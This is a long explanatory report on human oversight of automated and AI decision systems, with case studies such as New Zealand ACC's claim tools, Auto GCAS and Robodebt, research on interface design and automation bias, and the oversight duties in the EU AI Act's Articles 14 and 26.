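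- *Observability*: the nurse must be able to see that the robot has stopped because of an obstacle and not a fault, along with the view from its camera. The robot's software also needs some sign of whether she is at the desk.
- *Predictability*: she must know what the robot will do if she doesn't answer, for example that it will back into an alcove after 20 seconds. The software needs a realistic figure for how long nurses take to reply.
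- *Directability*: she must be able to tell it to wait, to go round, or to clear the corridor immediately because a resuscitation team is coming. The robot must be able to ask her for a decision.

A designer who only set the robot at "level 7" would have found none of this. But the table is useful only if its ratings are accurate, and a designer who had never worked on a ward might well have put "can" in the robot's second row. The main evidence for the method is that Johnson's team used it to guide a simulated rescue robot in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and finished first. That is encouraging, but the team may have won because it had better programmers.

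### A tool that could only say yes

Another proposal, *dynamic and complementary allocation*, would reduce how much people have to coordinate with machines. It divides a decision into smaller parts and gives a machine complete control of a part only if the machine is better at it than people are. Nobody has to watch that part, so complacency does no harm there, and the operator can concentrate on the parts that need her. In some versions, people cannot interfere with the machine's part, because their corrections tend to add errors. The allocation is dynamic because a part that the operator and the machine can do about equally well may pass back and forth between them, which also keeps the operator in practice.

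A program can be better than people without being nearly perfect, though the proposal's supporters tend to treat the two as the same standard. If people get 10 per cent of cases wrong and a program gets 5 per cent wrong, the program still fails often enough that somebody needs to catch its errors. Leaving a machine unwatched is justified only if it is nearly perfect or its errors do little damage.

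New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) lets software accept injury claims, but only staff can decline them, according to its *Claims approval privacy impact assessment*. ACC insures everyone in the country against injury, whoever is at fault, and accepted 2,103,485 new claims in 2025, according to its *Injury claim statistics*. The software, introduced in September 2018, checks whether a claim is complete, sorts the accident into a type such as a fall, and then uses 12 million past claims to estimate the probability that the claim should be accepted. It accepts the claim if that probability is high enough, and can also accept it if a second score rates it as simple. All other claims go to staff.

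An error in the software's part of the job therefore costs ACC money but does not leave an injured person without cover. Errors also seem to be rare. In an October 2019 internal review, which ACC released with *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), staff checked 37,000 automatic acceptances and found 7 that should have been declined. At that rate, the software would have wrongly accepted about 220 of the 1.18 million claims it processed in its first year. The real number may be higher, because an assessor looked at a claim only if a checker suspected it, and people who almost never find an error tend to check less carefully. ACC could have tested its checkers by including some claims it knew should be declined.

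The same review shows how easily the division of work between software and staff can change. At first the software accepted 70 per cent of ordinary claims. The rest overwhelmed the staff who had to assess them, so ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks, and lowered it again in early 2019 to reach 90 per cent. The accuracy figures gave ACC good reason to think this was safe, but the backlog prompted the first change, and ACC might have faced the same pressure with a less accurate tool. An undated ACC page, *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*, puts the figure at 92 per cent. ACC still promises in its public explanation, *How we assess claims*, that the system won't decline any claims.

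### A tool that starts from no

ACC now also uses AI much closer to the decisions that the accept-only software was designed to avoid. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, used internal documents to describe HICO, a separate tool that ACC tried out from October 2025 and put into full use in June 2026. HICO, which runs on a large language model, reads the medical notes, scans and recorded conversations of people receiving weekly payments for minor injuries such as sprains, and picks out claims that may no longer qualify. A case manager reviews each one and may refer it to a clinical adviser.

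ACC insists that people make every decision. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports ACC's figures for the roughly 2,100 claims the tool has flagged so far. Half led to no change, so staff are clearly not approving everything it flags. The other half led to more support, different support or suspension, but ACC could not say how many fell into each group.

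Advisers may still be leaning towards HICO's view. In the trial, HICO sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess", and staff who referred a claim to an adviser had to explain "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". Advisers recommended suspension in 23.5 per cent of HICO's cases, compared with about 15 per cent when staff chose the cases by hand. HICO may be better at finding people who have recovered, but that wording could also produce more suspensions from the same claims. ACC could find out by giving advisers a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims, with a neutral question and without telling them which were flagged.

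The tool cannot have caused most of the growth in suspension letters that Bradley and Walton report, from 17,310 in 2021 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if every flagged claim had ended in suspension, those claims would account for about 3 per cent of the 2026 letters. The number of letters had also doubled in 2025, before the tool's full launch, and ACC attributes much of the rise to a new practice of sending the letter when a medical certificate expires.

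A person has the final say over every refusal under both ACC systems. With the accept-only software, staff see claimants whose claims have not yet been accepted, while with HICO they see claimants whose payments a machine has suggested stopping. Which cases the machine selects, and the information it provides about them, can matter as much as who makes the final decision.

### Who changes the setting?

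The division of work can also change during a shift. *Adaptive automation* adjusts its own share of the work, for example by taking over a task when the operator's performance drops. With *adaptable automation*, the operator sets that share. The two names are easy to confuse, so "self-adjusting" and "operator-set" are clearer.

A machine can keep people alert by handing work back to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures after the automation resumed. This doesn't show that the machine should decide when to hand work back, since a fixed schedule could have the same effect.

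Direct comparisons have not shown a clearly best way to set the level of automation. Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) had 36 people run a simulated process plant for four hours, partly in loud noise. Performance was similar whether the operator set the level, the software changed it in response to events, or it changed in response to the operator's performance. But people who set the level themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident, while those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. In a simulation of several unmanned vehicles (Kidwell and colleagues, 2012), letting operators set the level increased their workload but helped them detect changes.

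On this evidence, operators should usually set the level of automation themselves, since doing so takes some effort but keeps them involved. In an emergency, however, they need help most and have no time to ask for it. The software could then propose taking over a task and do so unless the operator objects, as at level 6, provided the handover would be safe even if she didn't notice it.

### When the final say makes things worse

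Many organisations give a person the final say because they assume that the person and the machine will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this assumption by combining 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples.

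On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks where people chose between fixed options. Creative tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not.

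The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same method for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. At identifying birds, people scored 81, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

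Some arithmetic shows how good they have to be. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then:

accuracy together = a + c(1 − a) − s·a

A person checking an AI's answers improves on its accuracy only if she is more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, where a is the share of answers the AI gets right. That means more than 2.7 times as likely when the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, and more than 49 times when it is right 98 per cent of the time. As the AI improves, a person whose judgement hasn't changed can therefore start to make the results worse.

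The averages compare the combination with the higher of two measured scores, which is often inflated by chance, so the combination looks slightly worse than it is. The experiments also measured things like accuracy and quality, and a court or hospital may want a human decision for other reasons, such as having someone accountable for it. Most importantly for function allocation, in over 95 per cent of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only 3 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing the task this way helps or hurts.

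Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. They found almost the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better where people and AI divided the work. This tentatively supports complementary allocation, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may also contain errors.

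The shortfall may not be permanent. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the original analysis and found that most experiments gave people little opportunity to learn when the AI was wrong. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when people learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. Employers could start telling operators how their cases turned out without waiting for better evidence, because that feedback is useful anyway.

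### When the machine should have the last word

If a person's final say can make results worse, a machine should be able to take over some decisions. The strongest case is a system that stops fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into terrain because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious from the force of a turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

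The US Air Force began fitting the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* to F-16s in September 2014. The system uses satellite positioning and a stored terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes the recovery as starting "at the last instant", and Air Combat Command lists activating only when necessary as a requirement. The pilot can still override the system, as Defence Blog notes, and on the F-16 does so with a switch on the control stick.

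Pilots accept the arrangement because the automatic recovery starts so late. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots descends about 180 metres a second. A warning that gave the pilot 1.5 seconds to react would have to come some 270 metres higher than an automatic recovery, and it would often go off while a competent pilot was flying low on purpose. Pilots would learn to ignore it or switch it off. The late recovery leaves the pilot in charge for as long as she could still save the aircraft herself.

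Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS first saved a pilot by pulling an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack. The magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes another case, in which a pilot from an allied country had passed out during a training manoeuvre. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* with 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so one count may be more recent. Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and they don't include how often it pulled up needlessly. But the case of the unconscious pilot is hard to doubt, because he could not have approved a recovery or recovered the aircraft himself. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is a forecast and deserves less weight. Aviation Week's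 *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the navy will fit the system too.

Few other decisions are as clear as letting the aircraft pull up by itself. Virtually no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the machine doesn't have to weigh her purposes against anyone else's. There is no time to ask her, doing nothing is fatal, and a needless pull-up usually does little harm. The machine also gives control back within seconds. MCAS on the 737 MAX acted without asking too, but its intervention created the danger. With HICO, there is plenty of time to ask a person, the claimant may have good reasons to disagree, and a wrong suspension can leave someone without an income. None of the reasons for the automatic pull-up would justify letting that software stop a payment.

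## What must operators be able to see and do?

Having the final say is of little use to an operator if she cannot see that something is going wrong, or has no good way to change it. Most screens show her plenty of readings, scores and alerts, but are less good at showing how the readings fit together or what the machine is about to do. They also rarely give her a reason to think before she agrees. Different interfaces address each of these problems.

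### Showing what should be true

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) propose deciding what to display by starting from constraints, as cognitive work analysis does, and in particular from the relations that hold whenever the plant is working properly. A fault breaks at least one of these relations. If the display shows that relation, the operator can see it break, even if no designer anticipated the fault. Engineers usually list possible faults instead and work out what information each one requires. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this method can't help with unanticipated faults, which they say cause most life-threatening accidents in large plants.

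Suppose water flows into a tank at 8 litres a second and out at 5. The stored volume must then rise by 3 litres a second:

inflow − outflow = rate of change of the stored volume

Suppose liquid flows into a tank 3 litres a second faster than it flows out, but the volume in the tank rises by only 1 litre a second. Either 2 litres a second are leaking out or a sensor is wrong. A conventional display shows the inflow, outflow and level in separate places. Each reading may be within its normal range, so no alarm sounds, and the operator finds the fault only if she does the subtraction. An ecological display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, and join their ends with a line whose slope shows how fast the level should be rising. She would then notice a steep line next to a level that was barely moving.

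To find the relations worth drawing, designers use Rasmussen's *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes the same plant at several levels. Process plants usually need five. For a tank that supplies warm water, they might be:

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Deliver 5 litres a second at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | The balances of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | Pumping, storing, heating |
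| Physical function | The settings and capacity of each pump, valve and heater |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like |

Operators can move up the table to see why a part is there, or down to see how the plant achieves something. For example, an operator who sees that the water is too cold can check the energy balance, find that too little heat is going in, and then look only at the parts that supply heat.

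Vicente and Rasmussen want the relations drawn as pictures because people are quick and fairly dependable at judging by eye. They cite an experiment by Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by looking or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer with arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers were spread more than ten times as widely as the answers judged by eye, because some mistakes were enormous.

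### What happened in the simulators

Vicente and Rasmussen report an early test with DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs. People watched it for less than 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the readings and said what, if anything, was wrong. One display showed only the component settings and the plant's goals, while the other added the higher levels of the hierarchy. People diagnosed faults better with the fuller display, but mainly if they already understood the theory behind the plant. The test did not require them to control the plant.

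In a later study, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people ran a version of the plant over six months. Those with the ecological display generally detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them sooner, though individuals differed a great deal.

Professionals have benefited too, but less consistently. Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested professional operators in an industrial simulator. Those using an ecological display finished faster and took fewer control actions than those using the existing screens. Diagnosis improved only with a second version of the display, which added information about the operators' tasks.

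Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested three kinds of display with six licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. Plant procedures could resolve the problem in only half of the scenarios. The ecological displays had a clear advantage only in the other half, and only in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm. After the alarms started, the choice of display made little difference, although the theory predicted that it would matter.

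An advantage before the first alarm is valuable because operators have the most time and the least help then. But each crew faced only one unfamiliar scenario with each display, and a single expert scored them as they worked, so the result needs repeating. The petrochemical study suggests that the advantage may have disappeared because operators responding to a fault need to know what to do next as well as which relation has broken.

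These displays also depend on their sensors. A failed flow meter can make an intact tank look as if it is leaking. Ordinary sensor noise seems less serious. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013), people reached their targets faster with an ecological display at every noise level tested.

Ecological interface design is harder to apply outside physical processes. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that attempts to apply it in other fields led to usability concerns and misunderstandings. A display in a benefits office could show legal rules, but no physical conservation law would make a wrong fraud score stand out. Designers need other ways to help people check decisions like these.

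### Feeling what the machine intends

A driver has less time to study a display than a plant operator. David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer developed *haptic shared control*, in which the driver and the automation turn the same steering wheel. A motor pushes the wheel towards the automation's target angle. The driver feels the push and can follow or resist it, so she doesn't need a switch to take over.

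If the driver and the motor both act roughly like springs, the wheel settles at a weighted average:

wheel angle = (D × driver's angle + A × automation's angle) ÷ (D + A)

D and A measure how stiffly the driver and the automation hold the wheel. If the driver steers straight ahead (0 degrees), the automation steers toward 10 degrees, and both are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 5 degrees. If she tightens her arms until she is three times as stiff as the automation, it settles at 2.5. By choosing A, the designer decides how hard it is to overrule the automation. An average can also be worse than either plan. If she steers to pass an obstacle on the left and the automation steers to pass it on the right, a compromise takes the car into it.

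Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested the idea with 42 people driving through curves in a simulator. Compared with manual driving, shared control reduced the largest deviation from the ideal path by 11 per cent, and drivers reversed their steering 16 per cent less often. Full automation reduced the deviation by 35 per cent but left the driver with nothing to do except watch. Keeping the driver involved therefore meant giving up about two-thirds of the possible gain in accuracy.

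Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) tested what happens when the guidance fails by switching it off without warning near the end of each drive. Drivers who had had continuous guidance steered worse for a short time afterwards, while those whose guidance had acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre did not. But continuous guidance had kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, and drivers were more satisfied with it than with the simplest form of occasional guidance.

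A brief loss of accuracy is acceptable if the driver still has her hands on the wheel. But guidance that switches off is a milder failure than guidance that pushes the wrong way. The wheel also gives no warning of a hazard the automation has missed. If the sensors don't detect a pedestrian, the driver feels the same steady push as on an empty road, so she still has to look.

### Advice that matches the operator's own strategy

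Operators sometimes reject sound advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this with 16 air traffic controllers. The controllers first resolved simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close together. Later they saw the same conflicts, disguised so that they would not recognise them, along with a solution that supposedly came from a machine. The solution was actually either the controller's own earlier one or a colleague's, which was different but also workable.

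Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster. They still rejected some of their own solutions, perhaps because people don't solve the same problem the same way every time, or because they thought the solution came from a machine.

This is good evidence that an operator accepts advice more readily when it matches her own strategy, but it doesn't show that she makes better decisions, because both kinds of solution were workable. Matching could even make her less likely to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a controller's usual approach works badly in 10 conflicts out of 100. If a tool also does badly in 10, but its failures are unrelated to hers, both will fail in only about 1. If the tool copies her approach perfectly, both will fail in the same 10, and its matching advice will make her more confident that she is right.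 Westin and colleagues suggest using matched advice mainly when a tool is new, to help people accept it. That seems sensible, as long as someone has tested the tool's solutions independently.

### Explanations and forced pauses

In a 2021 test by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept a program's advice whether it was right or wrong. Explanations are the usual proposal for making people check advice, because an operator who can see why a program flagged a claim should notice when the reason is bad. But a fluent reason can make an answer seem more trustworthy without making it easier to check.

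Language models have the same problem. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. In maze experiments that year, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking much easier.

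Explanations can also help an operator decide what to correct. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car that is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree. Its camera may be dirty, or its software may not treat the soil as something to avoid. If an explanation tells the driver which it is, she can fix the right problem. Herrmann has not tested this, but it is a more modest and realistic aim for an explanation than persuading her that the machine is right.

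*Cognitive forcing* changes when people see the advice, so that they have to think first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people, who chose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. One group chose before seeing the program's suggestion and could then change their choice. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they asked. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, with a simple explanation.

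People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with the forcing designs than with the explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may help least the people who most need prompting to think.

Users' ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between interfaces meant to encourage checking. A company that asks its staff which version they prefer may well end up with the one that lets the most errors through. However, the experiment used a low-stakes task and lasted one session, so it cannot show whether a claims assessor would still make a serious first judgement after six months, or would enter anything to get to the next screen.

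### Interrupting without switching off

Once an operator has found a problem, she needs a way to deal with it that doesn't create another. Emergency braking systems in lorries sometimes brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the system off where this happens and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which the system comes back on and signals that it is active again.

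*Intervenability* means that people can interrupt, correct or redirect a running process for a limited time, after which the normal process resumes. *Reconfiguration* is a permanent change to the process. For example, if a driver presses the button at every motorway entrance, the brakes probably need to be reconfigured.

Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they require. One of his examples is a program that warns when a pump is about to fail, and the levels might look like this:

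| Level | What the plant operator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the warning and waits for new information |
| 2 | Changes the decision, for example by postponing the replacement |
| 3 | Raises the threshold for this one case |
| 4 | Tries the new threshold on old cases to see which correct warnings it would have lost |
| 5 | Changes the rule for certain future cases |
| 6 | Changes several connected decisions, allowing for their side effects |

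He sets out seven requirements for an interface that supports this:

- People can easily get the information they need to decide whether to intervene, and can see what the effects may be.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control.
- The controls are quick to reach and easy to use.
- People can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary.
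- The system records interventions and their effects, preferably with the reasons.
- People can choose among the kinds of intervention that suit the work.
- They can correct only the part that is going wrong, whether that is the sensing, the decision or the action.

The second requirement is especially important because the machine takes control back. *From Interaction to Intervention*, an earlier paper by Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, illustrates this with the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco. The pilots expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed, but it was in a mode that did not. A driver who has lost track of the time could be just as surprised when her brakes come back on. The paper also suggests that two people could be required to start an intervention, but either could end it. That would suit a control room better than a lorry with one driver.

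A stop button meets only some of these requirements, because it ends the machine's activity but may not leave people safe. Suppose a program adjusts the dose of a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up, and raises it too far. If the nurse presses stop and the pump shuts down, the patient's blood pressure may collapse. She needs a control that returns the pump to the last dose a doctor approved. Even this may not be enough, because the patient has already received the extra drug and may need other treatment. Designers have to work out in advance what state would be safe at each point in the process, and make sure the operator can reach it from wherever the machine has stopped.

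Some actions can't be undone. If a program wrongly suspends someone's weekly payments, the agency can restart them and pay what it owes, but the person may already have lost her home. For actions like this, the operator needs to intervene before the machine acts.

Herrmann derived the seven requirements from existing design rules and analysis, not from experiments, and acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface. He thinks laboratory tests would be difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations that researchers can't anticipate or reproduce systematically. That seems too pessimistic, because Lau and colleagues gave nuclear crews faults that no procedure covered. Researchers could use such faults to test two versions of a control panel, one with only a stop button and one that also lets crews pause, correct and undo.

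### Where to put the effort

Vicente and Rasmussen argue that an interface should never demand more thought than the task requires. Buçinca and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they had to think more than they wanted to. They can both be right, because the effort serves a different purpose in each case. Hunting through screens for three readings and subtracting them in her head doesn't help an operator, but forming her own view of a case can show her that the machine is wrong.

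The nuclear experiment supports the first half of this. Lau and colleagues report that crews monitored better with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones, and that their workload appeared to be lower. Designers should therefore make it as easy as possible to see the state of the process and what the machine is doing.

Deliberate effort takes time, so it matters where designers ask for it. In an invented example, a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the operator normally catches 4 of them. If she makes her own decision first, she catches 12 but spends an extra 30 seconds per case. Doing this for every case takes an extra 500 minutes and catches 8 more errors, or about one an hour. If half of the errors fall in 100 cases that the office can identify beforehand, doing it only for those takes an extra 50 minutes and catches 4 more errors, or one every 12 or 13 minutes. The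 saving depends on knowing where errors are likely, which can change with the tool's next update. The operator may also assume that a case is safe because she wasn't required to decide first.

It is usually easier to predict what harm an error would do than where it will occur. A warehouse program that orders too many boxes does little harm if a clerk can cancel the order the next day, so it needs a good undo function more than a forced pause. When the decision is whether to stop someone's income or give a drug, the possible harm justifies asking for the operator's own judgement first, provided she has enough information to form one and her employer gives her the time. The employer should also keep these first judgements and compare a sample of them with independently established answers. If they become no better than guesses, the extra step only adds delay.

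## What must employers and the law provide?

An interface can prompt a claims assessor to make up her own mind before she sees the tool's advice, but only her employer can give her the time to do it. The employer also decides how many cases she handles in a day, what happens to her when she overrules the tool, and whether she ever finds out whether her decision was right. If she has too many cases and a manager who dislikes overrides, a better interface won't help her much.

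### A job that a person can do

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) applies principles from research on satisfying and manageable jobs, which began long before offices used AI, to work with AI. A well-designed task is complete, from preparation and planning to doing the work and checking it. It matters to somebody else, calls for several skills and leaves some choice about how to work. It also gives people feedback and a reason to talk to one another. Someone who spends the day approving a program's output may have none of this, because the program does the interesting part and the person rarely hears how the work turned out.

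What overseers look for can change how they feel about the job. In the 2025 workshops on AI marking, Faas and colleagues worked with twelve experienced markers. One looked for answers that had received too many points, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Two of the four groups designed screens without a button to accept or reject each test because they did not want to mark everything again.

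Overseers also need real authority, which a job description may not give them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes a program that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories. The categories determined how much help jobseekers got. Advisers could override the program, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

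Targets can have the same effect as a ban on overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared benefit claimants' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management's targets rewarded the number issued, and many went out without a proper review. An employer who wants people to overrule a tool must set targets that allow it and must not punish reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong.

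*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts oversight failures into five categories. It classes too little power and too little time to react as workflow failures, and unsuitable workplace demands as outside pressure. Only one category covers the overseer's own failings, such as bias or fatigue, and even fatigue may result from how the employer has organised the job.

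### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Besides their usual teaching and marking, each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, gave out four questionnaires, and ran workshops after six and twelve weeks.

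The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload. But they found the task repetitive, couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, and felt cut off from the students. One tutor called the task time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". In week nine the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose what to review, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and found the work less dull |
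| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own comments | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| New instructions for the assistant | Put the tutors' comments into practice | Showed that comments could matter, but happened only once |
| Messages to students | Let tutors correct a misunderstanding directly | Useful for specific mistakes, but students could not reply |
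| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little needed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |

Seven of the eight tutors felt more competent at the task by the second workshop than at the first, and the eighth felt the same. Seven also rated their connection with other people the same as before or lower, although they had praised the sharing page. The researchers suspect that the page made them notice what was missing. These ratings are weak evidence because there was no comparison group, the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and their other work probably increased towards the end of the semester. The study also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

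The interviews are more informative about what a new interface could not fix. The tutors still didn't know whether their comments mattered, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them change the assistant. That was reasonable, since a tool can learn errors from careless approvals. But an employer who delays changes for this reason can still tell overseers what happened to their comments.

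The tutors also had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Software can show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues point out that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide what it should do. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation makes that decision.

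### Keeping checkers alert

Employers can also try to make people check more carefully by holding them accountable for their accuracy, which seems to help, at least in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Robodebt shows what can happen when staff are held accountable for their speed instead.

Planted errors test whether people are paying attention. In X-ray screening, software called Threat Image Projection adds images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends it as a way to keep people engaged. We can be more confident that planted errors measure attention than that they improve it, but the measurement alone would be useful. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish program that scores the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, which could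 mean either that the program is good or that the officers agree with everything it recommends.

If an employer plants 30 errors in an assessor's cases and she catches 6, her catch rate is probably between 8 and 39 per cent. The employer then knows, before a real error harms anyone, that her checking is a weak safeguard. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, and the software must remove them before they affect a claimant. If the employer uses the results to punish assessors, they may learn to hunt for the planted errors and ignore everything else.

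Showing operators examples of failures during training can also reduce automation bias, according to research that the EDPS cites. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent the bias, because trained people may still follow bad advice, but less often.

A *second reviewer* is a popular safeguard but may add less than expected. If one reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, two who work independently and just as carefully will catch 84 per cent. But people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort. If each catches only 40 per cent, the pair catches 64 per cent, slightly more than one careful reviewer at twice the cost. If each catches less than about 37 per cent, the pair catches fewer errors than one careful reviewer.

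EDPS distinguishes between having a second person review the first one's decision and having two people decide separately without knowing each other's answer. Deciding separately should protect better against loss of effort, since neither person can rely on the other and the employer can measure each one's accuracy. But if both have seen the tool's recommendation, it may mislead them in the same way.

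*Rotation* can mean limiting the terms of auditors and review panels, which the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they examine. It can also mean moving operators between tasks during a shift so that they don't lose attention. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention supports frequent task changes, though only indirectly. Someone new to a tool has not yet learned where it fails, so an employer should rotate people within a group who all know the tool.

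Employers also need to schedule practice without the tool, because a busy assessor will not find time for it herself. It is still unclear how much practice a skill needs. If assessors practise by deciding one case in twenty without seeing the tool's advice, the employer also gets a steady supply of independent judgements to compare with the tool's.

### Articles 14 and 26

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and public benefits. Article 14 applies to the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

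- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system or stop it safely.

If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the article requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration and border authorities.

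Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

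These duties cover the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs, but do less for her attention and motivation. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A benefits agency could train an assessor, give her an override button and still hand her 300 cases a day. A regulator or court would then have to decide whether she had the necessary support.

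Chiodo and colleagues object that the law doesn't distinguish enough between ways of involving a person. A route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer her several to choose from, or work out the route with her step by step. People might say she is "in the loop" in all three cases, but the first planner gives her no way to change the route except by refusing it.

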